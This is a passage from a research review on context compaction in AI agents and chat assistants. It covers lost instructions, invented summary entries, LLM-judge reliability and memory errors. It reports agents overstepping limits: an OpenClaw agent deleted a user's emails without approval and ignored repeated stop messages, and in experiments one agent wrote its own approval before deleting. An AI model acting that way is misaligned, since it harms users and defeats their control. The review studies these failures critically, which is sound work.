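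The lower baseline also has a weakness. LLMLingua-2, a compressor that deletes individual tokens, kept none of the planted instructions in the tool-use scenario but still had an effective retention of 0.075. Shortening a history evidently changes the model's choices even when the instruction is gone. A summary of the same history without the instruction would be a better baseline. Until one is used, a value such as 0.08 is weak evidence that any of the instructions survived.

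Effective retention sometimes cannot be calculated because there is no lower baseline. Wang and colleagues could not calculate it for their tests at 220,000 tokens, because the model that answered the requests could not read the full history. They also could not calculate it for the natural instructions, because those agents had worked under the instructions from the start, and deleting the original sentence would not remove its influence on everything that followed.

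Results also depend on which model reads the summary. With the same compactor and conversations, effective retention was 0.13, 0.24 and 0.28 for three readers. When gpt-oss-120b could reply freely and use tools instead of picking an option, effective retention fell from 0.11 to about 0.06 on the same six instructions. The upper bound in that test was 99.7%, so the model could follow the instructions when given them.

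Grading free-form replies usually requires a judge, but a program can check some actions. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gives an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. A program then inspects the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address. The same method could test whether the Lisbon assistant booked without approval. It would be less useful for testing the promise to flag non-refundable fares, because the assistant can keep or break that promise in many different wordings.

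All these tests cover only the instruction the researcher chose and the request that follows it. The paired continuations of Min, Wu and colleagues avoid this limit but require many extra runs.

### Slipstream

Chen, Pan and colleagues found a way to use fewer resources when comparing a summary with the behaviour it is supposed to support. Normally an agent stops while the compactor works. Everything it does afterwards depends on the summary, so researchers can't tell from its behaviour what the summary got wrong. If the summary names only two of three candidates, Declan and Brian, the agent will investigate those two sensibly and never notice that the third is missing.

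In Slipstream, the agent keeps working from the full history while the compactor writes the summary. Both start from the same text, and neither receives the other's output. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken 2.1 more steps on average on BrowseComp, a set of web research tasks, or 3.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix.

An LLM judge then reads the summary and those steps, but not the old history. It gives one grade from 0 to 10 for whether the agent went on to pursue what the summary lists as unfinished, and another for whether the summary contains the facts the agent relied on. If the average is at least 7, the agent replaces the old history with the summary and keeps the new steps word for word. If it is lower, the judge describes what is missing or wrong, and the system repairs the summary before the agent uses it.

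Three cases from real runs illustrate the errors at stake:

- In a research task, the agent had partly verified a candidate called Tom and still had to check Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification. Tom was the right answer, and the agent never returned to him.
- In a coding task, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed.
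- In another research task, the agent had identified an 18-inch-tall sideshow performer as Tom Thumb. The summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent searched for the wrong man.

The first case is an omission, the second is a distortion, and the third combines an omission with a false replacement. Omissions made up roughly 90% of the failures in these workloads. A search for contradictions would miss the omission in the first case, because the summary was correct that Declan and Brian were awaiting verification.

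The check works only if errors appear while the agent still has the full history. On BrowseComp, 97% of first visible errors appeared at the first step after compaction and all of them by the second. On SWE-bench Verified, 60% appeared at the first step, 88% by the third and 96% by the sixth.

Slipstream raised the share of solved tasks in all 12 combinations of model, task set and compaction threshold. The gains ranged from 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. With Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified, for example, the share rose from 22.0% to 30.8%. A version that ran the compactor in parallel but accepted every summary did about as well as ordinary compaction, so the gain came from the judge and the repairs. The judge rejected only 1.0% to 3.5% of summaries on BrowseComp and 5.4% to 8.5% on SWE-bench Verified. So few rejections could still produce these gains because the thresholds were low enough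 for an agent to compact several times in one task, and a single bad summary can ruin the task.

The pass mark is lenient. A summary that scores 10 for the plan and 4 for the facts averages 7 and passes, although the judge's instructions describe a 4 as missing key information the agent depends on.

The timing figures also make the method look better than it is, because they omit rules that were lost but that no step touched, which produce no visible error. In the Lisbon chat, the user might discuss museums for forty messages before asking for a flight, and a judge that saw only the first few would have no reason to notice that the approval rule was missing. An ordinary chat also has no agent that keeps working while the compactor writes, because the assistant waits for the user. A chat product could keep the full history for a few more turns and compare the replies, but Chen, Pan and colleagues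 did not test this. Their evidence comes from two small open models on research and coding tasks.

### How reliable are the LLM judges?

*Governance Decay* used three judges from different model families to decide whether the rule had survived in each of 81 compaction summaries. Any two judges agreed in 62% to 83% of cases. One judge answered "dropped" every time. By majority vote, 63 of the 81 summaries had lost the rule, so this judge matched the majority in 78% of cases without distinguishing summaries that kept the rule from those that lost it. Its constant vote also biased the majority towards "dropped", because a rule could count as surviving only if both other judges said it had.

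Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure when most answers are the same. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each answer. For the judge that always answered "dropped", both are 0.78, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

Changing the judge can also change the main result. Salle and colleagues found a loss rate of 19% in coding sessions, but the rate rose to 24.5% when a judge from another model family scored the same summaries. That is about 15 more lost requirements out of 269.

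A judge can also give different answers to the same request. Min and Chen had GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that wrote the summaries, judge its own entries. They sent it the same 40 requests, covering 1,598 entries, five times. It changed its answer on 8.6% of the entries, while Jev changed its answer on 2.1%. Jev was also better at telling supported entries from unsupported ones. Given one of each, it scored the supported entry higher about 91% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Other language models supplied the labels used to calculate these two figures. Two rounds of labelling agreed on 98.7% of entries, and the researchers settled only the disagreements.

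Human labels exist, but the samples are small.

| Study | What people labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 50 summaries, one annotator: is the planted instruction there? | The judge agreed on all 50 |
| Salle and colleagues | 110 summaries from coding agents, one of the researchers: does each of three rules survive? | κ from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the rule |
| *LANTERN* | 100 fact checks, two annotators: is the answer in the text? | The judge agreed on 91, κ = 0.81 |
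| *HaluMem* | 700 chat sessions, eight annotators: are the reference facts and questions right? | 95.7% correct |

The *HaluMem* labels are a check on the test data, not on the judge. The other checks are encouraging for narrow questions about whether a particular rule or fact is present. Wang and colleagues also ran a second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,985 summaries, and it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98.5% of them. In 16 of the 21 cases where the judge and the human disagreed in Salle and colleagues' work, the judge marked a rule as kept that the human marked as dropped, so their loss rates for those rules are probably a little low.

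Figures from different studies are not comparable even when the judges agree with a person, because the judges use different definitions of what counts as kept. For the three rules, Salle and colleagues told the judge to assume that a rule was lost unless the summary stated it explicitly. For the requirements in real coding sessions, they also accepted a summary that clearly implied one. Wang and colleagues accepted paraphrases but not a vague similarity of theme. If a user had asked the assistant to book nothing without approval, a summary that ended "waiting for the user to confirm the flight" could count as keeping the rule under one definition and losing it under another.

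## How often do summaries drop instructions and promises?

In February 2026 an AI agent started deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, without her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and can operate email and other services. Yue had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that the request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction, she wrote, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

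Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them.

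The compaction explanation comes from Yue herself. Her screenshot shows the agent's commands and her replies but not the summary, so it doesn't show whether the summary left out the instruction. When someone suggested that the agent had been following other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all of those she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something".

Compaction would also not explain why the deletions continued after Yue told the agent to stop, only why they began. In the screenshot, she writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, and the agent carries on. These messages were new, so it cannot have carried on because an old one was lost. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word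 "stop". None of her three messages was that word alone, which may be why she had to run to the computer and end the program there.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation in a test inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), most of them from a public archive of the energy company Enron's email. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a tool that could delete emails without further approval, so only the instruction prevented it from deleting them early.

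When the context passed 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b summarised it with the prompt from Pi, which OpenClaw also uses. The prompt includes a section for any constraints and preferences the user mentioned. The agent then continued from the summary, while a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going." but never approved a deletion.

The agent deleted no emails before the compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after the compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

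These 100 sessions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only 20 summaries. The researchers continued from each summary five times, with a different phrase each time. Five of the summaries still included the instruction, which accounts for 25 of the sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%). The difference is large, but the 8% figure comes from only five summaries.

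The comparison with the period before compaction also has a weakness. No agent continued past 100,000 tokens with its full history, and an agent that has been through most of an inbox may be more inclined to start deleting whether or not its history has been compacted. The sessions with the repeated instruction are a better comparison because they started from the same summaries and the same state of the inbox. They suggest that the missing sentence caused the deletions in somewhat more than half of the sessions that had any.

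In the other 13, the agent had just read the instruction and deleted emails anyway. One agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation but called the deletion tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summaries may also have contributed to the deletions by changing the task. In one session that the researchers describe in detail, the summary left out the instruction and turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam, which would make "Keep going" sound like permission to delete them.

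### Retention in CONPACT

The inbox experiment tests one instruction in one situation. Wang and colleagues tested more broadly in *Lost in Compaction*, planting 15 instructions in histories of about 100,000 tokens, as described earlier. Their test suite, CONPACT (COMPINT in an earlier version of the paper), has three scenarios: ordinary chat, tool use and long research tasks. When an instruction was in the first user message, the compactors kept it in 17% of cases on average.

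| Compactor | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.0% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 0.0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
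| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The 17% matches the plain average of these 24 figures, so it depends heavily on which compactors the researchers chose. The first two don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, so it is bound to lose an instruction from the first message. The other, LLMLingua-2, deletes individual tokens and had to cut 100,000 tokens to 500. Without these two, the average is about 23%. The three small open models average 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, averages 50%.

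GPT-5.4-mini did this with histories of 220,000 tokens, more than twice as long as those the other compactors received. The researchers wanted to use longer histories, since OpenAI's documentation lists a 400,000-token window for the model, but the API began to reject requests at around 250,000. The GPT-5.4-mini results are less precise because they come from 20 histories per scenario instead of 50.

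Ordinary chat was the hardest scenario for most compactors, and the best result there was 28.3%. Compactors had an average of 257 user messages to search for requirements in a chat history, compared with nine in a tool-use history and only one in a research history. That one message held both the task and the planted instruction.

This may explain why GPT-5.4-mini's results with Pi's prompt ranged from 98.0% in research down to 6.7% in chat. A prompt that works almost perfectly for an agent can fail in a chat app. The prompt's section for constraints helped the compactors a great deal when the user had written few messages. It did not help in chat, where both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini did better with Anthropic's shorter prompt, which has no such section. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of chat to the number of turns but did not test why the section stops working. Pi's prompt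 tells the compactor that it is reading a conversation with a coding assistant and asks it to keep each section concise, neither of which suits a chat with hundreds of different requests.

### Which instructions are easiest to lose?

Retention depends heavily on the length of the history. In the tool-use scenario, it was about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the histories grew. The summaries, however, were only slightly longer for longer chats. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 511 tokens on average for chats of 10,000 tokens and 614 for chats of 100,000, so it had to cover ten times as much material in nearly the same space.

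A system could therefore keep more instructions at each compaction by compacting earlier, but it would then compact more often. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so their results don't show whether compacting earlier would keep more instructions over a whole conversation.

An instruction's position also matters. In the tool-use scenario, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept 36% of the instructions from the first user message, 57% of those from the middle of the history and 80% of those from the last message. The researchers think this is because late instructions are closer to the request to summarise, which comes right after the history. When they tested this by halving the histories to 50,000 tokens, retention rose by 23 percentage points for instructions at the start, 13 for those in the middle and only 1 for those at the end. If only the amount of competing material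 mattered, the late instructions should have gained too.

Many products keep the most recent turns word for word, so a late instruction often survives even if the summary omits it. A rule from the beginning of a chat, such as the one about the bad knee in the flat-hunting example, survives only if the summary includes it, yet its early position makes it the most likely to be left out.

Repeating an instruction helps. Most of the gain comes from the first ten repetitions, though few people would repeat a request that many times in a chat, and there is no further gain beyond about thirty.

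Emphatic wording helps a little. The researchers tried two additions, "For the rest of this session" and "This is an important constraint:". In the tool-use scenario, retention changed as follows:

| Compactor | Neither | "For the rest of this session" | "This is an important constraint:" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 9.1% | 18.5% | 22.0% | 24.1% |
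| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 24.4% | 36.3% | 38.3% | 37.1% |

The main results all use the wording that includes "For the rest of this session". People often leave out any such phrase, and omitting it roughly halves retention for gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt. In this respect, the main results overstate how well summaries retain instructions.

Retention also depends somewhat on the type of instruction. Instructions about how the assistant should reach an answer, such as "Always do a web search before answering" or a request to restate each question first, had the lowest average retention with every compactor that kept any instructions. Preferences between equally good options, such as metric over imperial units, tended to do best, but even their retention averaged only 36% across the three scenarios with gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt.

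The ranking is tentative because each type has only three instructions, so one unusual sentence can shift the result. The order also changes between scenarios. In tool use, for example, instructions about what the assistant may disclose did slightly better than preferences. Salle and colleagues' findings from real coding sessions give the ranking some support. Process instructions were among those most often lost, although the summaries kept about 81% of the user's requirements overall.

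### Instructions that people really wrote

Wang and colleagues collected their 126 natural instructions from GitHub issues, where people report bugs or ask for changes. They searched the issues for phrases such as "do not" and "unless requested", used language models to pick out the real instructions, and checked the selection by hand. One instruction to the coding agent was to "just ignore the runtime errors" about sending tracing information.

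gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept the largest share of the natural instructions, 28.6%, and the other compactors based on language models kept between 21.4% and 27.4%. Most compactors kept a smaller share of the planted instructions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, kept 22.2% of the natural instructions but at most 3.3% of the planted ones.

Some of the difference arises because coding agents repeat the natural instructions while they work. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of these instructions, although the issue containing them is at the very start of each agent's record. The researchers also observed the repetition directly in some sessions. A chat assistant may also repeat an instruction, as when it introduces a recipe with "since you're vegetarian". Rules that come up often in a conversation are therefore probably safer than the results for planted instructions suggest.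 A rule such as "book nothing without my approval" lacks this protection if nobody mentions booking for weeks.

Some of the natural instructions may also have been reasonable to drop. The records follow the agent's work through to a solution, so an instruction about how to fix the bug may no longer apply by the end. The judge checked only whether the summary contained the instruction, not whether it still applied.

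### How far do the rates apply to real chats?

The chat histories, which join many separate ChatGPT conversations, are the least natural part of CONPACT. Wang and colleagues argue that a real user may also bring many different requests to one chat window. They add that compactors lost instructions in the other two scenarios, where each tool-use history consists of about seven pieces and each 100,000-token research history of only one.

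This answer supports the general claim that summaries lose instructions, but not the figures for chat, because every chat history in the suite has many joins. The researchers say that the low retention in chat may be due to both the length of the interaction and its lack of coherence. Their data can't separate the two, so someone who spends weeks planning a single move in one chat might lose far fewer instructions than the table suggests.

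Planting an instruction in a finished conversation causes another problem, because the assistant wrote its replies without seeing it. Suppose "Reply in bullet points only" is added to the first message, but many of the roughly 250 replies that follow are in ordinary paragraphs and the user never complains. A careful human reader might conclude that the user no longer cared about bullet points. The researchers told their judge to ignore whether the assistant had obeyed, but the compactor had no such guidance. The natural instructions avoid this problem because the coding agents had them from the start, but the compactors lost most of those too.

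Salle and colleagues object that most of the compactors are open models with windows of about 128,000 to 140,000 tokens, and that the researchers simulated compaction by cutting off the histories at 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues reply in part with GPT-5.4-mini, which also lost many instructions and did poorly on chat. They tested no larger commercial model because the GPT-5.4-mini runs alone cost about 800 dollars. They also considered whether a model might summarise badly because another model had written the history. When gpt-oss-120b summarised research histories it had written itself, it still kept only 8.4% of the instructions.

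But the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and the open models supports the objection. GPT-5.4-mini is a modest commercial model, yet it keeps five times as many instructions as the open ones, so their average is a poor guide to how a leading chat product would perform. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5.4-mini and may keep even more. CONPACT gives no figure for them, and the 6.7% result is a reason not to assume that a better model solves the problem with every prompt.

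The inbox experiment is the best reply to another objection, that a single sentence in 100,000 tokens is an unfair test. A compactor that shortens a history by a factor of more than 100 has to leave out almost everything, and a rule about bullet points may not deserve a place. But the inbox instruction was part of the user's only request and concerned an action that could do real damage, and the compactor's prompt asked for the user's constraints. The summary still lost the instruction in 15 of 20 cases.

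There is strong evidence that small open models lose most early instructions in a long history, and good evidence that a mid-sized commercial model loses many in some settings. CONPACT suggests this could also happen in a coherent chat with a leading product, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

### Promises and joint agreements

All of these figures concern what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues define the instructions they study as ones the user issues, and Salle and colleagues listed only the user's requirements. Neither team measured how often summaries retain agreements between the user and the assistant, or promises the assistant made, such as the one in the Lisbon chat to flag non-refundable fares.

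How often summaries keep user instructions is a poor guide to how often they keep the assistant's promises, since a compactor may treat the two differently. Pi's prompt calls for constraints "mentioned by user", which wouldn't particularly lead the compactor to include promises from the assistant's messages. The prompt in Anthropic's software kit does call for promises made to the user, but CONPACT uses the company's shorter default prompt. However, an assistant that keeps a promise may mention it repeatedly, and the results for the natural instructions suggest that such repetition makes a summary more likely to include it.

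Agreements are also difficult to summarise because they are often spread over two messages. If the assistant asks "Shall I give every rent in euros?" and the user answers "Yes, please", the compactor has to combine the two messages and recognise that the answer applies to every later rent. CONPACT does not test this, because all 15 planted instructions are complete sentences in a single user message. The separate list of user instructions that Wang and colleagues propose as a repair could in principle include such an agreement, because the model that maintains the list also reads the assistant's previous message to interpret the user's reply. The list would leave out a promise that the assistant made unprompted.

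Yue's agent made a promise of this kind after it deleted her emails. According to Windows Central, it apologised and said that from then on it would "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". It also said it had saved this as a hard rule in its memory, which Tom's Hardware identifies as a separate file whose contents survive compaction. If the agent had made the promise only in the chat, the next summary could have dropped it, just as, by Yue's account, the earlier one dropped her instruction.

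## How do summaries distort or invent what was said?

Most compaction prompts require the summary to include what the user has decided and what should happen next, as well as a shorter record of the conversation. If the transcript doesn't contain this information, the compactor has to infer it, and the inference goes into the same summary as the facts. The model that continues the conversation often can't distinguish the inferences from the facts.

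In the Lisbon chat, the user preferred Lisbon but hadn't decided. A prompt for a list of decisions leaves no obvious place for an open question, but "Going to Lisbon" fits well.

In October 2026 Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of widely used agent systems, and 21 of them ask for decisions or next steps. The prompt for Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, for example, asks for "The current plan and the IMMEDIATE next step". The prompt for OpenClaw, the agent in the inbox incident, requires separate sections for decisions, open to-dos and pending user requests. The survey doesn't cover Claude Code or the compaction services in OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, but the default prompt in Anthropic's documentation also asks for next steps.

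The position of the summary can add to the confusion. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the summary as a user message. The model therefore receives the compactor's conclusions where it normally finds the user's own words. In a notice before each summary, the developers of Hermes, another agent, tell the model to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions".

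### Entries without a source

Min and Chen measured how much of a summary comes from the compactor's own reasoning. They ran OpenClaw's compactor three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the compactor. They set compaction to trigger at about 4,000 tokens, far below the model's limit, so that it would happen within a task. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries in total. Min and Chen then used the judge model Jev to search the tool results and the previous summary for each entry's source.

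| Section of the summary | Entries | Share without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The compactor rarely invented a name, number or date. To-dos and pending requests were 15% of all entries but about 61% of the entries without a source.

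Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos were still there in the next summary. But the compactor added new ones each time, so every summary contained about four.

An entry "without a source" may still be faithful. Min and Chen did not count the user's task description as a source, but OpenClaw's software puts that task at the top of the pending requests in every summary. Across 667 summaries, these task entries make up roughly half of the 1,384 entries in that section. Most people would call them faithful, so the 86.1% is a poor measure of how often the compactor made up a request.

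The figure for to-dos is also too high, because Jev often misses an entry's source. Min and Chen describe their shares as upper bounds, and their check of Jev suggests that the true share is far lower. For the check, other language models labelled 300 entries, half of them decisions and half to-dos. Jev recognised only 64.2% of the entries they labelled as supported.

The number of entries without a source can be worked out from the correctness results reported earlier. Of 298 entries, 24 were incorrect, and 92.2% of entries with a source and 90.6% of those without one were correct. These figures fit together only if about 53 entries had no source. Even if all 53 were to-dos, only about 35% of the to-dos in the sample would lack a source, roughly half the share Jev reported.

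The similar correctness rates also mean that most of the compactor's inferences did no harm.

### When an inference becomes an action

Some inferences did cause harm. Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen set aside nine of these because the reference solution wrongly compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. For the other 35, language-model annotators worked back from the failed check to the action that caused it. In 29 runs, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool results supported only 4 of these entries, contradicted 3, and gave no support for the other 22.

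In 15 of the 29 runs, the compactor changed the meaning of the user's request when restating it. In one of these runs, the agent sent a friend every movie title instead of the requested ones.

In another five runs, the compactor added a deliverable that the user had not requested. One user asked for a refund, and the summary added a to-do to verify and report the resulting transaction. The agent then submitted the number 8217 as its answer to a task that expected no answer. In three runs, the summary contained a false statement. One user wanted the total they had sent to their roommates, and the agent's sum included $531 that did not match the transactions. The last six runs mostly involved an earlier choice by the agent or a partial result that the summary presented as complete.

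In one case from Min and Chen's main experiments, a small change in wording distorted the user's request. The user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log has a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed the answer for meditation to no. The summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. It failed the task in two of three runs. In the third, the summary contained the same entry, but the agent completed the task correctly.

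In all these cases the agent could still read the user's original request word for word. Ordinary chat is riskier in this respect, because compaction usually removes the earlier requests as well. If a chat summary turned "I did not meditate" into "leave out meditation", the model would have no original to check it against.

But 29 out of 35 is weaker evidence than it seems. After a compaction, an agent gets much of its plan from the summary, so many of its successful actions probably carry out summary entries too, but Min and Chen traced only the failed runs. The agent might also have misread some of these requests without any summary. On a separate set of 168 tasks, it failed about 16% of runs with its full history and 23% with OpenClaw's summaries. The failures are also not independent, since nine of the 35 come from variants of one task. When Min and Chen counted each combination of task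 and failure pattern once, 15 of 19 cases followed a summary entry.

More than one compactor makes errors of this kind. Chen, Pan and colleagues found similar ones in research and coding agents, such as the summary that extended an edit from one file to all of them. No study has traced failures this way in ordinary chat.

### A result that was never saved

A summary can also overstate something that is in the transcript. Tamba (2026), in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, describes this happening in Claude Code. Some long-running commands timed out after printing part of their output, and the summaries recorded this partial output as confirmed results. Later sessions, including some with a different version of the model, relied on the summaries without rechecking.

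An article on Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026) about the paper gives more detail on a case in which lines on the screen suggested that parts of a job had succeeded, but the output file contained eleven error messages and no successful entries. The article compares this with a laboratory instrument that displays a reading but never saves it.

This is a distortion rather than an invention, because the output appeared in the transcript. The summary left out the exit code, 143, which showed that the system had stopped the command. A check that only looks for a matching passage could therefore pass the entry.

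Tamba documents four instances from one 48-hour project and does not estimate how common the error is. Ordinary chats rarely involve long-running commands, but an assistant that can make bookings could cause the same problem. If it writes "I'm booking the hotel now" and the booking then fails, a summary that lists the hotel as booked would leave the user without a room.

### What users have reported

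In July 2026 a Codex user reported a problem with a long task they had set up in stages, which required the agent to get their approval after each one. According to the user, a compaction happened while the agent was waiting for approval, and the agent then applied the approval decision from the previous stage to the current one and continued without an answer.

Another user described an invented history in *Cursor's Conversation Summarization BUG*, a 2026 post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor. While working on a feature, the agent began looking for files from technology the user didn't have. When the user questioned it, the agent replied that the summary contained made-up user quotes, including "I want to create an AWS Lambda function".

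The agent's explanation is weak evidence, because a model can be wrong about the cause of its own mistakes and the user did not post the summary. The reply from Cursor's support is stronger evidence. After some confusion about which product the user had been running, support staff described a known issue in which summarisation "makes up context that wasn't actually in the conversation", and said a fix had come out after the user's version, from late February 2026.

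Such reports can't show how common these errors are, because they come only from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it. An invented preference that sounds plausible would be much harder to notice than files for the wrong technology.

### Wrong speaker and changed meaning

The most direct evidence on chat comes from Ramnath and colleagues, who had annotators check 192 summaries. The annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of them. Hallucinations here include wrong speakers, changed meanings, facts linked to the wrong thing, turns in the wrong order, invented statements and explanations that the summariser added. Most of these error types each appeared in about 15% to 30% of the summaries.

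In a separate category, 20.8% of the summaries presented a speaker's statement as fact. This happened mostly near the start, because people often begin by explaining why they are asking. Invented statements and added explanations were most common at the end, where the summariser tended to add a comment of its own.

The summaries behind the 70.3% figure averaged a little over four sentences, and a typical error affected only one of them. The annotation was also strict. A guess that someone wanted a steak recipe because they were hungry would count as a hallucination, though few users would mind it. The annotators for *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which develops checklists for LLM judges, were more lenient. They accepted plausible interpretations in a summary's closing remarks, so the paper relaxed some of its checks for conversation summaries.

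The conversations had only 4 to 20 turns, and the summariser was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model now well behind the best. A newer model may make fewer errors, but a compactor also has to summarise far longer conversations.

Changes of meaning are especially hard to detect automatically. Ramnath and colleagues tested four LLM judges with a measure on which guessing scores 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at detecting wrong speakers, with a score of about 73%. GPT-5 was the best at detecting changed meanings, but scored only 55%. The researchers suggest that the judges let through larger changes in meaning than the annotators did. An automatic check could therefore miss the change from a medical limit to "prefers lower floors".

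### Lost doubt and dropped negation

Language models also tend to make uncertain claims sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, while the model's paraphrase presented it as the only one.

In one study, five models paraphrased or rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with the new version, in both orders, and judged which expressed more certainty. Certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

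The imbalance was larger for whole abstracts, which the models summarised as well as paraphrased and simplified. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. For full radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the claims, and one of the five models lowered it slightly more often than it raised it.

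These judgements are subjective. In a test with 129 people, participants agreed little with one another, although the judge matched the group's average view better than a typical participant did. Belem and colleagues did not validate the method to the same standard for whole documents, so they treat those results as initial evidence.

Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones at preserving certainty. When the models rewrote scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. The news style explains some of these changes, since journalists also remove doubt. By the same measure, human-written news changed the certainty of 23.9% of findings.

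It is unclear which of these rates is closest to chat. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may handle radiology reports better because each describes one particular patient, so the model has no familiar general claim to fall back on. A user's travel plans are similarly specific, which is a reason to expect a lower rate. But people express doubt more loosely in conversation than in a medical report. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) covers transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, which are closer to chat in this respect. Summarising them removed conversational expressions of doubt and made formal ones more frequent, but not by enough to make up for the loss. A compactor might therefore keep "the fare may change" and lose the doubt in "Lisbon, I guess".

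There is less evidence about dropped negation. Ramnath and colleagues include it under changed meaning and give no separate figure. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* has a separate check for whether a summary preserves negations, conditions and exceptions, but gives no failure rate for negation alone. The habit log shows why searching for the word "not" would be a poor test. The compactor kept the negative sense of "did not meditate" but wrongly applied it to the line in the log instead of the answer.

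### False and outdated memories

Products that store memories from chat make related mistakes. *HaluMem*, by Chen, Niu and colleagues, tests such products on simulated conversations. In one example, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported them. The user thanks it and mentions "Linda and Joseph", but the product stores the assistant's mistake, Mark, as one of the friends. In another example, a user who has come to like parrots mentions once disliking them, and the product stores the dislike.

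The researchers planted false details of this kind in the assistant's messages. Mem0 stored about 43% of them, and another product, Supermemory, stored about 48%.

No product scored above 62% for the accuracy of everything it stored, although entries that matched a fact in the test data scored between 86% and 92%. For Mem0, this implies that the remaining entries, about 5,700, averaged only 14%. That score may be low partly because the judge penalised true details missing from the reference list, but it also suggests that products which store a lot of extra material store many errors with it.

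Irrelevant conversation made this worse for some products. In a longer version of the test, the researchers added unrelated questions and answers until each user's history reached about a million tokens. Supermemory stored 77,134 entries, up from 22,551, and its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 29.7%. Mem0 stored only 2,433 entries, down from 16,291, and left out nearly all the facts it should have kept.

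Most outdated memories came from missing updates. When a fact changed in the shorter test, Mem0 recorded the change correctly in 25.5% of cases, wrongly in 0.45%, and not at all in 74.0%. The rate of wrong updates is low partly because a product that never recorded the original fact usually can't update it. If it did record the original, a missing update leaves the old value in place, so a summary could give the Lisbon user's old limit of 1,800 euros.

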